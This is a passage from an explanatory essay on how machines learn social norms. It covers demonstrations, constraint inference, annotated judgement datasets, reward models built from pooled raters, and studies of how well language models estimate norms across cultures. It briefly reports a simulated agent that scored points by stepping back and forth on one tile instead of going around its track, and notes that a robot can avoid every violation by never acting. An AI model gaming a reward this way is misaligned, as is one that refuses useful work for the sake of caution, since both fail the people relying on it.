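where *g* is how much the person cares about acting appropriately.

The formula can explain why Ana waits to eat on a working day but not on Saturday, when she is alone. Let *g* be 3 for Ana, and let the appropriateness of eating early be −1 on a working day and 0 when she is alone. Eating early is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her on a working day and 2 on Saturday. The formula can also explain why people share differently in two games with the same possible outcomes. Bicchieri herself describes norms in terms of preferences, though conditional ones.

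But we can't tell from the formula where the −1 comes from. In the lunch-rule office, nobody minds when others eat, so the robot would not find a preference against early lunches however carefully it asked. It would have to learn what people believe about each other. In an office without the rule, Ana could have the same tastes and the same *g*, but the number would be 0.

A preference about other people's conduct also isn't always a norm. Ben may hate Ana's humming even more than he hates people smoking near the food. If nobody else would back him up, the robot has learned that humming annoys Ben, which is worth knowing, but Ana hasn't broken an office norm. A defender of the view that preferences are enough could add other people's preferences about humming, and their beliefs about what everyone else prefers, until the description matched the norm. The description would then include the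 expectations that Bicchieri's definition requires, so the disagreement would be mostly about terminology.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences that take norms into account as only a partial solution, because they are still preferences and have many of the same limitations. If the company moved the robot to the office upstairs, the robot's estimate of how strongly people react to disapproval might still be roughly right, but the robot would have to learn again when people there eat lunch.

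## Learning norms from demonstrations

A robot new to an office can start learning its norms by watching the people there. But norms also cover what people must not do, which is hard to learn from demonstrations because people who keep a norm never demonstrate breaking it.

Suppose one shelf of the office fridge is labelled with Carla's name. In a week of recordings, Ana and Ben never take anything from that shelf, but they also never stand on the fridge or pour milk into the kettle. The robot could only repeat what it had seen if it treated everything missing from the recordings as forbidden, while treating all of it as allowed would eventually lead it to serve Carla's yoghurt to Ben.

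### What people could have done but didn't

Some omissions are more informative than others. Nobody has much reason to pour milk into the kettle, so it is no surprise that nobody does. But a hungry person has a good reason to take food from a full shelf at eye level. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea, usually called constraint inference. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for the rewards that explain behaviour. Here the designers supply a simple goal, such as getting something to eat quickly, and the program looks for prohibitions:

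1. It predicts how an agent would behave if it pursued this goal and knew no norms.
2. For each possible prohibition, it calculates how much of this norm-blind behaviour the prohibition would rule out.
3. It discards every prohibition that someone broke in a demonstration.
4. From those that remain, it adds the one that rules out the most.
5. It repeats the process with that prohibition in place, and stops when another one would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

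Suppose an agent that ignores norms would take food from Carla's shelf on 60% of visits. The chance that it leaves the shelf alone on five visits in a row is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. If the shelf is forbidden and everyone complies, the chance is 100%, so the robot's observations are about 98 times as likely with the prohibition as without it. A robot that started out 10% sure that the shelf was off limits would now be 92% sure, if it considered no other explanation.

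A robot needs more observations to learn norms against things that people are rarely tempted to do. If a norm-blind agent would put its feet on the table on 10% of visits, there is a 59% chance of seeing no feet on the table in five visits, even if no norm forbids it. The robot would need 44 visits to bring that chance down to 1%. Scobee and Sastry saw an extreme case in a simulated grid, where agents walked from one corner to another. One of the forbidden moves was a diagonal step away from the goal. The program never identified it, because agents would hardly ever have made that move anyway. This mistake is harmless as long as the robot has the same goal as the people it watched, but it could matter if someone gives the robot a different goal.

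With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low bar for adding prohibitions, the program matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the prohibitions it inferred were false. We should expect such errors from a robot that considers many possible norms at once. If there are a hundred tempting but permitted acts, and each has a 1% chance of being absent from the demonstrations by chance, the robot will infer one false prohibition on average.

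Constraint inference can detect arbitrary norms because it doesn't require knowing what a norm is for. Suppose ten mugs all hang with their handles to the left. If an agent that ignores norms would hang each mug either way with equal probability, the chance that it would hang all ten to the left is about 0.1%.

### Other reasons to leave the shelf alone

The 92% was too high, because Ana and Ben might avoid the shelf for another reason, such as disliking yoghurt. Suppose the robot starts by giving a 10% probability to a prohibition, 10% to dislike, and 80% to neither. After five visits, prohibition and dislike are at 48% each. Watching for another year would bring both to 50%, but the robot still couldn't tell which was right, since Ana and Ben would avoid the shelf in either case.

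The robot could distinguish a norm from dislike by watching whether Ben eats the same yoghurt when it is on an open shelf. If he does, he doesn't dislike it. Ana may use whichever shelf is nearest out of habit, but habit is a poor explanation if that shelf is empty and she goes out to buy lunch while Carla's is still full. The best evidence comes from occasions when people give something up by holding back. To recognise these, the robot has to know what people wanted, so it needs to learn something about preferences before it can learn this norm.

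Even then, demonstrations alone don't show what people expect of each other. Ben may leave the yoghurt because he likes Carla, or because he would never take anyone's food, whatever his colleagues did.

People may also avoid something because they can't do it. Scobee and Sastry count both prohibitions and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a car is constrained by a law against driving faster than 100 km/h and by how hard its engine can accelerate. They tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program first learned how people crossed the space when it was empty, then inferred from the new paths that something was in the middle. It also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden.

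The kitchen robot has to distinguish what people can't do from what they mustn't do. If Ana never uses the mugs on the top shelf because she can't reach them, a tall robot could help by getting one down. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies demonstrators limited by their controls, view or precision, and aims to let robots find better ways of doing the task without those limits. This is useful for the mugs, but a robot that attributed every omission to inability would also take things from Carla's shelf, which people leave alone because of a norm.

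### Too many prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry's program had to work through a list of separate situations, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a neural network that scores each action in each situation from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). The method repeatedly trains an agent to pursue the goal within the current prohibitions, then lowers the scores of what the agent does and raises the scores of what the demonstrators do. It also includes a penalty that discourages needless prohibitions.

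They illustrate the idea with two bridges. An agent that wants only to reach its goal quickly takes the lower bridge, but an expert who knows there is a lion on it takes the longer route over the upper one. The learner doesn't know about the lion, but it can infer from the detour that it should stay off the lower bridge.

In one test, an agent was supposed to go around a track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto certain tiles. It scored more by stepping back and forth on one tile, but after learning from demonstrations, it went around the track. In another test, the researchers applied prohibitions learned with a simulated four-legged robot to two others, one of which had two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert.

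Robots using two simpler methods broke no prohibitions in this last test, but they had learned to avoid so much that they could hardly do their tasks. They earned less than robots that ignored the prohibitions. A kitchen robot could keep every norm in the office by never leaving its charger. Counting violations is therefore a poor way to judge whether a machine has learned a norm, unless the test also measures how much the machine gets done.

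Both methods learn strict prohibitions, and in Scobee and Sastry's version a single violation is enough to stop the program from learning one. Suppose the robot sees twenty visits to the fridge, and on one of them Ben takes Carla's yoghurt. The program would have to discard the prohibition. But if people break a norm on 5% of visits, the chance of exactly one violation in twenty is about 38%. Without a norm, the chance of exactly one visit to the shelf is less than one in a million, so a robot that allowed for lapses would become more confident of the norm.

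Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) presents a method for learning soft constraints, which an agent may break for a penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods for learning constraints in unpredictable environments, from few demonstrations and with several agents. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) warns that existing methods may still need many demonstrations and proposes an active learning method, tested in simulation and on a robot arm.

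### Norms that depend on the situation

Carla takes food from her own shelf every day. If the robot's description of the kitchen doesn't include who is opening the fridge, a strict program will infer from one recording of Carla at lunch that anyone may take food from that shelf.

To fix this, the description could include everything relevant, but the number of situations would then grow very quickly. If the robot can be in 100 places and each of ten colleagues wants either company or to be left alone, there are 1,024 combinations of moods, so the robot has to plan for 102,400 situations.

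In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of information. Each norm has its own reward function, which depends only on the robot's own situation. A small neural network weights each norm according to the current context, and the robot acts on the combined rewards. The program learns both the reward functions and the weighting from demonstrations. With one reward function for each colleague and one for the robot's main task, the kitchen robot would need 11 sets of 100 values instead of a value for each of 102,400 situations.

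The researchers tested this in two simulations. In the first, a waiter crossed a room towards the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and keeping away from those who didn't. After training on 500 computer-generated demonstrations, the learner behaved much like the expert. In the second, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to approach a supply point only if the runner stopped there. With five supply points, the new method learned to help while keeping interruptions fairly rare. The one older method fast enough to compare helped less and never learned to tell when the runner wanted to be left alone. As the number of guests or supply points grew, computing time rose steadily for the new method and exponentially for three older ones.

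These tests show that the method can separate contexts when someone has already listed the ones that matter, but not that it could discover, for example, that ownership matters in a fridge. The method also assumes that the robot's actions don't change the context, which is doubtful for a waiter, since a guest who has just had a sandwich is less likely to want another. The "norms" in both simulations amount to giving people what they want and otherwise leaving them alone. A stricter test would include a norm that nobody's wishes explain, such as the office's lunch rule.

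### Robots that walk among people

A robot that has learned to move acceptably in one place may not do so in another. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) notes that a hospital robot has to recognise emergencies and keep out of the way of staff, so it needs very different norms from a robot in a home.

About a decade ago, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a robot to move through an office by learning from the paths of pedestrians. Their model captures both whether people pass each other on the left or right and small variations in how they walk. It predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's, by assuming that people cooperate to avoid collisions, an assumption the researchers say would fail in an evacuation. People judged the computed paths to be more human than those of other methods.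 Someone could also teach the robot by steering it remotely, which is useful if people want it to behave differently from a pedestrian.

*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. The system learned from 2 million paths reconstructed from online videos, 1.7 million simulated paths and 340,000 from real robots. It also learned from 1.2 million images in which people had outlined the ground where walking was acceptable, such as pavements and crossings. Finally, the researchers rewarded it for staying clear of lawns, driveways and other unacceptable ground.

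They tested it with a simulated four-legged robot on 180 routes through parks, streets, offices and a campus. Their main score for social behaviour is the share of distance that the robot covered on acceptable ground, with zero for any run in which it failed to reach the goal. The score rose from 58.0 with real-robot paths alone to 82.5 with everything included. But a robot can raise this score just by failing less often. Dividing it by the success rate gives the share of acceptable ground in successful runs:

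| Training data and method | Successful runs | Overall score | Acceptable ground in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of real robots | 65.0% | 58.0 | 89% |
| Adding paths from videos | 76.7% | 62.9 | 82% |
| Adding simulated paths | 82.2% | 69.8 | 85% |
| Adding human outlines and other annotations | 84.4% | 78.2 | 93% |
| Adding rewards for acceptable paths | 86.1% | 82.5 | 96% |

Most of the overall rise came from the robot reaching the goal more often. Millions of extra demonstrations helped it get there, but the share of acceptable ground in its successful runs didn't rise, and may have fallen. That share improved only when the researchers added annotations. The comparison is rough, because a better robot also completes harder routes, and the annotations included written explanations and general questions as well as outlines. But adding rewards without the annotations didn't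 help either, and the share stayed at 85%. The result fits the difficulty described at the start of this section, that a path across a pavement doesn't show that the lawn beside it is off limits.

On a real robot, the full system completed 51 of 60 runs at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, compared with 37 for the best of the older systems. These trials measured only whether the robot arrived. The simulated score also covers only one kind of norm, where to walk, so it would not penalize a robot that stayed on the pavement but pushed between two people who were talking.

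People may also want robots to follow different norms from their own. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot that detected people from far away and changed lanes early. When the robot approached people head-on in a hallway, they preferred this to the more usual behaviour of reacting at short range. At a blind corner, where it couldn't see far ahead, there was no significant difference. But some participants would have preferred the robot to keep moving smoothly while they stepped aside. Recordings of people passing each other would not have shown this preference.

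### Rules that people can read

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to stay away from Carla's shelf, and Carla now wants it to fetch her milk for everyone's tea. If the robot stores what it learned as a large set of numbers, nobody in the office can find the part about the milk. Scobee and Sastry's program produces a list of prohibitions that someone could read and edit, but the neural network that replaced it does not. SocialNav can outline the ground it classifies as acceptable and explain its decisions in words. However, its path planner uses the network's internal signals rather than the written explanation, so correcting the explanation wouldn't necessarily correct the path.

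Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that machines should infer explicit rules instead of rewards, because people can understand, discuss and correct rules. They also argue that ordinary reward functions can't represent some norms. In their example, a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. The patient signals only now and then, so the robot has to remember the last signal. They trained an inverse reinforcement learning program on demonstrations of the correct behaviour. The program's description of each moment included any signal given at that moment, but no earlier signals. In 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps.

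The pot norm has the same structure. When Ana and Ben are both in the kitchen with an empty pot, the robot can't tell from the scene which of them should refill it. It has to remember who poured the last cup.

A defender of rewards can argue that the program failed because it had no memory, and that adding the patient's last signal to the description would fix it. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but reply that designers can't know in advance which past events will matter for a norm the robot hasn't learned yet. That is fair, though they also concede that another way of learning what to remember could solve the problem. So the experiment shows that a learner needs the right memory, which is a separate issue from whether anyone can read what it has learned.

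Their alternative searches through possible rules in a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". The consent rule would be roughly "once the patient consents, give care until they withdraw consent, then give none until they consent again". A rule scores well if the demonstrators broke it much less than someone acting at random would have, and the search also favours short rules. The comparison with random behaviour is needed to screen out rules such as "always wash the mug, or don't". Every demonstration fits that rule, but so does random behaviour, so the fit is no evidence of a norm.

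The researchers tested this on simulated agents that pursued random rewards in a small grid and followed no rule. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred rules earned nearly as much as the agent it had watched. But the researchers did not show the program discovering the consent rule. They say it could in principle, but that searching for such a complex rule would take a long time. The program also needs someone to supply the basic terms, such as "consent given". A readable rule is easier to correct than a hidden reward, but in 2018 it was much harder to learn.

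### Children who copy too much

Children face a similar problem when they watch an adult do something with no obvious purpose. In a typical experiment, an adult opens a box to get a toy, but first does something unnecessary, such as tapping the box. Many preschoolers copy the unnecessary action too, which psychologists call over-imitation.

*Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning* (Kenward, Karlsson and Persson, 2010) argues that children copy a needless action when opening a box because they have learned a norm, not because they think the action helps. Most of the five-year-olds in the study did not say that the needless action was necessary, although most did say so about a comparable action that was. They could explain what the necessary action was for, but were unsure why they would perform the needless one. Four-year-olds usually left out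 the needless action if an adult had already done it. The children seemed to have learned that they ought to perform it, without knowing why.

In a later experiment by Kenward, three- and five-year-olds watched a puppet skip an unnecessary action that an adult had demonstrated. Most of them protested, some even after the puppet had reached the goal, which made it obvious that the action was not needed. Protesting is stronger evidence of a norm than copying, because it shows that the children expected someone else to comply. But they were generalizing from one adult's behaviour, so they may have inferred a norm that did not exist, as a program does when it has too few demonstrations.

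But children don't copy everything. In *Rational over-imitation* (2016), Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers were less likely to copy a needless action when it had a material cost.

Copying an action may be sensible for a learner who isn't sure what the action is for. Suppose Ben knocks twice on the coffee machine before he uses it, and a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that his colleagues expect everyone to do this. If the robot would lose 2 points for annoying people by breaking such a norm, skipping the knock has an expected loss of 0.6 points. Knocking loses it only 0.1 points, so it should knock. If Ben instead poured away the first cup every morning, and the robot would lose 1 point for wasting a cup, it should skip that step unless it thought there was more than a 50% chance that people expected it.

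A machine that only copies can't make this distinction, because it doesn't estimate how burdensome an action is or whether anyone would mind if the machine stopped doing it. It would knock and pour away the first cup every morning, even after Ben had left the company.

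## Learning norms from annotated judgements

The robot's designers could ask Ben's colleagues whether it is all right to use the coffee machine without knocking on it, rather than guess why Ben knocks. If they all say they don't mind, the robot can stop knocking. The designers can also ask about things that nobody does. Weeks of recordings might not show whether people avoid Carla's shelf because of a norm, but asking them whether it is all right to take her yoghurt would probably make this clear.

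An annotated judgement is a human verdict on a described act, which researchers record in order to train or test a model. They usually work in this order:

1. Choose a set of situations.
2. Describe acts that someone might perform in them.
3. Ask people for verdicts on those acts.
4. Combine the verdicts where people differ.
5. Train a model to predict the combined verdicts.
6. Test the model on cases it has not seen.

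The researchers have to make choices at every step, and these choices affect what the model learns.

### Where the situations come from

*SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 60% were titles of posts on two online forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The rest came from an advice column and a collection of short everyday stories. People mostly write to such forums and columns when something has gone wrong, so the dataset probably covers quarrels much better than uneventful everyday situations.

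The researchers then paid people to write one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The writers had to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to describe an action, judge it, and make sense on its own. It also had to be fairly general, so a rule against refusing to share macaroni cheese with one's younger brother would be too specific. People wrote 292,000 rules this way, but the instructions favour norms that apply in many places over the habits of a particular office.

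Workers also labelled the rules along 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action was, whether it was legal, and how much pressure people would feel to do it or avoid it. Labelling pressure separately from goodness is useful because some actions in the collection are morally neutral, yet people feel strong pressure to do or avoid them. An arbitrary norm, such as hanging mugs with their handles to the left, would be in this group.

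Workers also labelled each rule with a guess at how many people would agree with it. This guess comes closer than a worker's own opinion to what members of a group expect of one another. But the collection's over 4.5 million annotations include only 365,000 full sets of labels for 292,000 rules. At least three quarters of the rules must therefore have had no more than one set, so the estimate of agreement usually came from a single person.

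Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write rules for new situations and to match requested labels. When people checked the results, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 depending on the label, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers limited their aims to English-speaking cultures in North America, and noted that people elsewhere would judge a kiss on the cheek as a greeting very differently.

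### How much context to describe

A short description leaves the reader to imagine the rest. If asked only whether it is all right to take yoghurt from the fridge, most people will imagine someone taking their own.

In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by reversing the usual procedure. They gave workers a behaviour and a place, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a cafe is normal for a customer but not for a barista who is serving. Workers could specify many details, such as people's roles and ages, the time of day and the country. The resulting collection contains 155,000 norms.

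Such norms don't combine in a simple way. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and usually fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A model that learned the first two judgements separately would probably get the third wrong.

Another problem is that the label "expected" covered both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, so it mixed injunctive norms with descriptive ones. A robot that learned from this label might start leaving spoons in the sink because most people in the office do.

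The researchers trained their workers carefully and paid them a median of $30 an hour. Even so, only about half of the finished annotations were fully correct in the view of most people who checked them. A model that reproduced the annotations perfectly would do no better by that standard. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what people knew. One worker had written that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at their New Year, but a checker who didn't know the tradition marked this as unexpected. Keeping only the annotations that most checkers accepted would have removed some errors, but also some correct statements about smaller cultures.

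### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, a 2021 program, learned from Social Chemistry and similar collections to judge acts that people described to it. It often assumed the most ordinary context. Ziems and colleagues report that it labelled both yelling and asking someone about their sex life as inappropriate. Their collection includes acceptable cases of both, such as yelling on a roller coaster and a doctor asking such questions at a routine check-up.

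More context would fix those mistakes, but critics also objected to the kind of answer Delphi gave. Ziems and colleagues, citing Talat and colleagues (2022), describe such programs as framed like universal oracles that must judge whatever people ask. A Delphi answer such as "It's rude" sounds like a fact about the act, but it is a prediction of what certain paid workers would have said about it.

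Supporters can reply that such a program is meant to describe people's judgements, not decide what is right. A robot needs to know that Ana will think eating at a desk is rude, whether or not she is right. I think this is a good defence of collecting the verdicts, but a weaker defence of how the program presents them. A description of people's opinions should include whose opinions they are and how far people agree. If the robot just tells Ben that eating at his desk is rude, he won't know whether everyone thinks so or only six people out of ten.

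### Telling disagreement from ignorance

In earlier work, researchers surveyed people about conduct in places such as a library and turned the answers into norms with explicit uncertainty. They used Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of representing evidence that distinguishes ignorance from disagreement.

Suppose the robot has to work out whether its colleagues expect people to wash up straight after lunch. An ordinary probability must divide 100% between "there is such a norm" and "there isn't". Dempster-Shafer theory allows some of the weight to stay uncommitted, which gives a range from the weight in favour of the norm to 100% minus the weight against it.

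In a simple version, each answer puts a weight of 0.3 on what the person said and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. Before anyone has answered, the range is 0 to 1. If Ana says yes, it becomes 0.3 to 1. If Ben then says no, there are four combinations:

- Ana's yes with Ben's uncommitted weight: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in favour.
- Ben's no with Ana's uncommitted weight: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 against.
- Both uncommitted: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
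- Ana's yes with Ben's no: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is contradictory.

The method discards the contradictory part and divides each remaining part by their total, 0.91. The weight on each side is then 0.23, so the range is 0.23 to 0.77. With five people on each side, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55.

The robot might give the norm a probability of 50% in all these evenly balanced cases, even the one where it had asked nobody. But it should act differently in each. If the range is 0 to 1, it should ask someone. If the range is 0.45 to 0.55, one more answer won't help much, because its colleagues are divided. It could wash up straight away, since nobody is likely to mind.

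The designers have to choose the 0.3. The calculation assumes that people answer independently and that every answer is evidence about a single fact. If 80 people say yes and 20 say no, the weight in favour of the norm is almost 1, as if the 20 were mistaken. But those 20 might all work upstairs, where people wash up at the end of the day.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Developers of language models rely heavily on a simpler kind of annotation. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model that scores each answer, and then they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

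The numbers usually predict the raters' choices through the formula used earlier for Ben's choices between two splits, with *k* set to 1. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

Suppose someone asks a language model whether they can start lunch at half past eleven. The model suggests waiting for the others in answer A and going ahead in answer B. If 70% of raters pick A, the rewards that best fit their choices differ by the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.85, with A's being higher.

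The 70% who prefer A could come from a single community. Or half the raters could come from an office with a lunch rule, where 90% prefer A, and half from an office without one, where 50% do. The gap is 0.85 in both cases. Separate reward models for the two offices would have gaps of 2.2 and zero. The pooled model is wrong about both offices, and you can't tell from its numbers that there were two.

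Suppose half the raters hang mugs with the handles to the left and half with the handles to the right, and each group prefers its own way by 90 to 10. The pooled split is 50 to 50, so the gap is zero, as it would be if nobody cared about mug handles. The reward model therefore can't distinguish two groups with opposite norms from a single group with none. Arbitrary norms are likely to differ between groups in this way.

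Hiring more raters doesn't help if the share from each office stays the same, and changing the shares alters the result without necessarily improving it. If three quarters of the raters came from the office without a lunch rule, 60% of all raters would prefer A and the gap would fall to 0.41. The recruiter would then have changed what the model learns about lunch, perhaps without meaning to.

The next stage of training can turn a majority opinion into a nearly universal answer. If the language model simply maximises the reward, it will always give answer A, however small the gap. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the answers the model gave before. If it was equally likely to give either answer at first, the best odds of A against B are

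*e*^(gap ÷ strength of the penalty).

With a strength of 1, the model gives A 70% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With a strength of 0.1, the odds of A over B are about 4,800 to 1, so the model would almost never give B, which three in ten raters preferred.

Developers could keep some of the lost information by recording which group each rater belongs to, or by grouping raters by their choices, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with Swiss train travellers. But developers would need to know which divisions matter, and the model would have to work out which group it was dealing with. A rater may also pick an answer because it is clearer or friendlier, regardless of what it recommends, so even a unanimous choice does not necessarily reflect a judgement about a norm.

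### Can a model guess the average verdict?

Language models also learn about norms from ordinary text, in which people often comment on each other's behaviour. Researchers can use annotated judgements to test how much the models have learned.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Coincidentally, they also had 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models five times to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and averaged the replies.

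GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, was off by 0.68 points on average. Every one of the 555 participants was further from the average than that. Part of this advantage came from the model being able to answer in decimals while people had to choose whole numbers. When the researchers rounded its estimates, it still beat 553 participants. They repeated the test with three newer models:

| Model | Average error | People it beat, using decimals | People it beat, using whole numbers |
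|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

However, the people gave their own verdicts, while the models estimated the average. Suppose half of a group rate talking on the phone on a bus at 3 and the other half rate it at 7. The average is 5, so everyone who answers honestly is 2 points away from it. A model that answers 5 is closer to the average than any of them, even if they all know that opinion is divided.

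Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider the comparison fair, because they think people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard as they see it. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so where people's own views differ from what they think the group believes, as with the landlords who would all rent to an unmarried couple but doubted that the others would.

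The blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) argues that the comparison between LLMs and people favoured people, if anything, because typical human opinion defined the right answers. This helps people as a group, but not an individual with unusual opinions, who may know the norm very well and disagree with it.

The test also measures the average of people's own ratings, which may differ from what they enforce. In the office with the lunch rule, Ana could still get nine frowns by relying on a model that predicted the average rating of early lunch exactly.

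Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce this ability. But their result doesn't isolate the effect of learning from language, because developers also refine such models using people's ratings.

### Asking people to estimate the average too

In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same research group removed the main difference between the tasks by asking 320 people to estimate American norms for the same 555 scenarios. They compared these estimates with those of six language models.

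The models still did clearly better than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if an act had to be either right or wrong, even though they were asked about an average. So the models' advantage in the first study was not just a result of people reporting their own opinions. But doing better than the average person is a weaker result than doing better than every participant. Some of the advantage may also come from the models more readily giving answers like 6.4, which isn't quite the same as knowing how to behave.

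The follow-up also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues had already seen signs of this. People rated reading in church at about 6.4, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.7, and two of the other three models also rated it too low. The researchers suggest that the models treated this as reading a novel during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies lower than people did. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

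Shared errors limit what one can gain by asking several models. Suppose each of six models has a typical error of 1 point, and their errors have a correlation of 0.49, the average in the 2025 study. The typical error of their combined estimate is then

√(0.49 + 0.51 ÷ 6) = 0.76.

Even averaging an unlimited number of such models would not bring the typical error below 0.7. Suppose that each person has a typical error of 2 points, but people's errors are unrelated. The average of 25 people's estimates then has a typical error of only 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4, so the crowd is more accurate than the models even though each person is much less accurate than each model. The study found a similar pattern, in which averaging several models helped little and averaging people's estimates helped a great deal.

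Combining people with models worked best because the two made different errors. In the invented example, weighting the two groups optimally would reduce the typical error to about 0.35. The kitchen robot could similarly start with a language model's guess about a norm and adjust it after asking a few colleagues.

But people can share errors too. The ten colleagues in the lunch-rule office all misjudge each other's private opinions, and if the robot averaged their guesses, it would make the same mistake with more confidence.

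### Norms in other countries

The 555 scenarios test knowledge of only one country's norms. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues built *NormAd*, a test based on 2,600 descriptions of etiquette in 75 countries. They vary how much the model is told, from an abstract value to the explicit norm, which helps to separate knowing a norm from being able to apply it.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, including a funeral, a library and a workplace. It reports that societies which put care and liberty ahead of values such as purity tend to be more permissive, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar. They are less permissive about behaviour that affects others badly in a particular situation.

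In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings. They first tested GPT-5, then registered two predictions, which they confirmed with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The variation between societies in the models' estimates was 43–49% of what the survey measured. Some of the measured variation is noise from small samples, but correcting for this raised the figures only to 47–54%.

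The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. Across societies, the correlation between their estimates and the survey results averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. Across scenarios within a single society, it was between 0.83 and 0.87. A model can do well within each society while giving almost the same answers for all of them, because many norms are similar in most places. For example, people everywhere may find it worse to laugh at a funeral than at a party. A model's success in the United States is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how norms differ in another country.

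The models did best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking, possibly because people write openly about cultural differences in what is vulgar but rarely about where it is acceptable to chat. Eriksson and colleagues treat this as provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

Estimates were somewhat more accurate for richer and more developed societies. These societies also had more typical norms and clearer differences between acceptable and unacceptable acts, which made their ratings easier to predict. When the researchers allowed for both differences, most and sometimes all of the link with development disappeared.

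Asking in the local language helped a little. Across 16 societies, the models' answers differed more between societies when the questions were in the language of the survey, but still less than the survey respondents' answers did. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful check because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the differences between them in either English or Arabic. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) reports a similar result for moral and civic questions, where a model's answers varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

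When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. But these answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. By that measure, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The models seem to default to their own slightly inaccurate picture of the United States.

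The survey is an imperfect standard because most participants were students and the researchers did not choose them to represent their countries. However, students' ratings were almost the same as those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. A mismatch in age or education therefore probably doesn't explain the poor results.

It is unclear why the models underestimate differences. Pooling raters from different communities could produce this effect, as in the example of the two offices, but the study didn't test how the models' training contributed. The models may lack the information, or they may have it and fail to use it when asked for a number. Within each society, they spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they don't avoid extreme numbers in general.

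Norms also change, so judgements collected in one decade can mislead a machine in the next. The researchers had ratings from a survey of 26 of the societies made about twenty years earlier. They asked the models to estimate norms at both times, then compared the estimated change with the change measured by the surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

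A robot in an office abroad could reduce these errors by using judgements from people who live in that country. But even a good national survey would not cover which way the office hangs its mugs, so the robot would have to learn that norm from the people who enforce it.

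## Learning norms from instruction, correction and sanctions

Those people could also tell the robot. If Carla says that everyone hangs the mugs with the handles to the left, the robot learns from one sentence what it would otherwise have to infer from many rows of mugs. It also learns that people expect this of each other, which it could not learn from the mugs alone.

### Telling the machine

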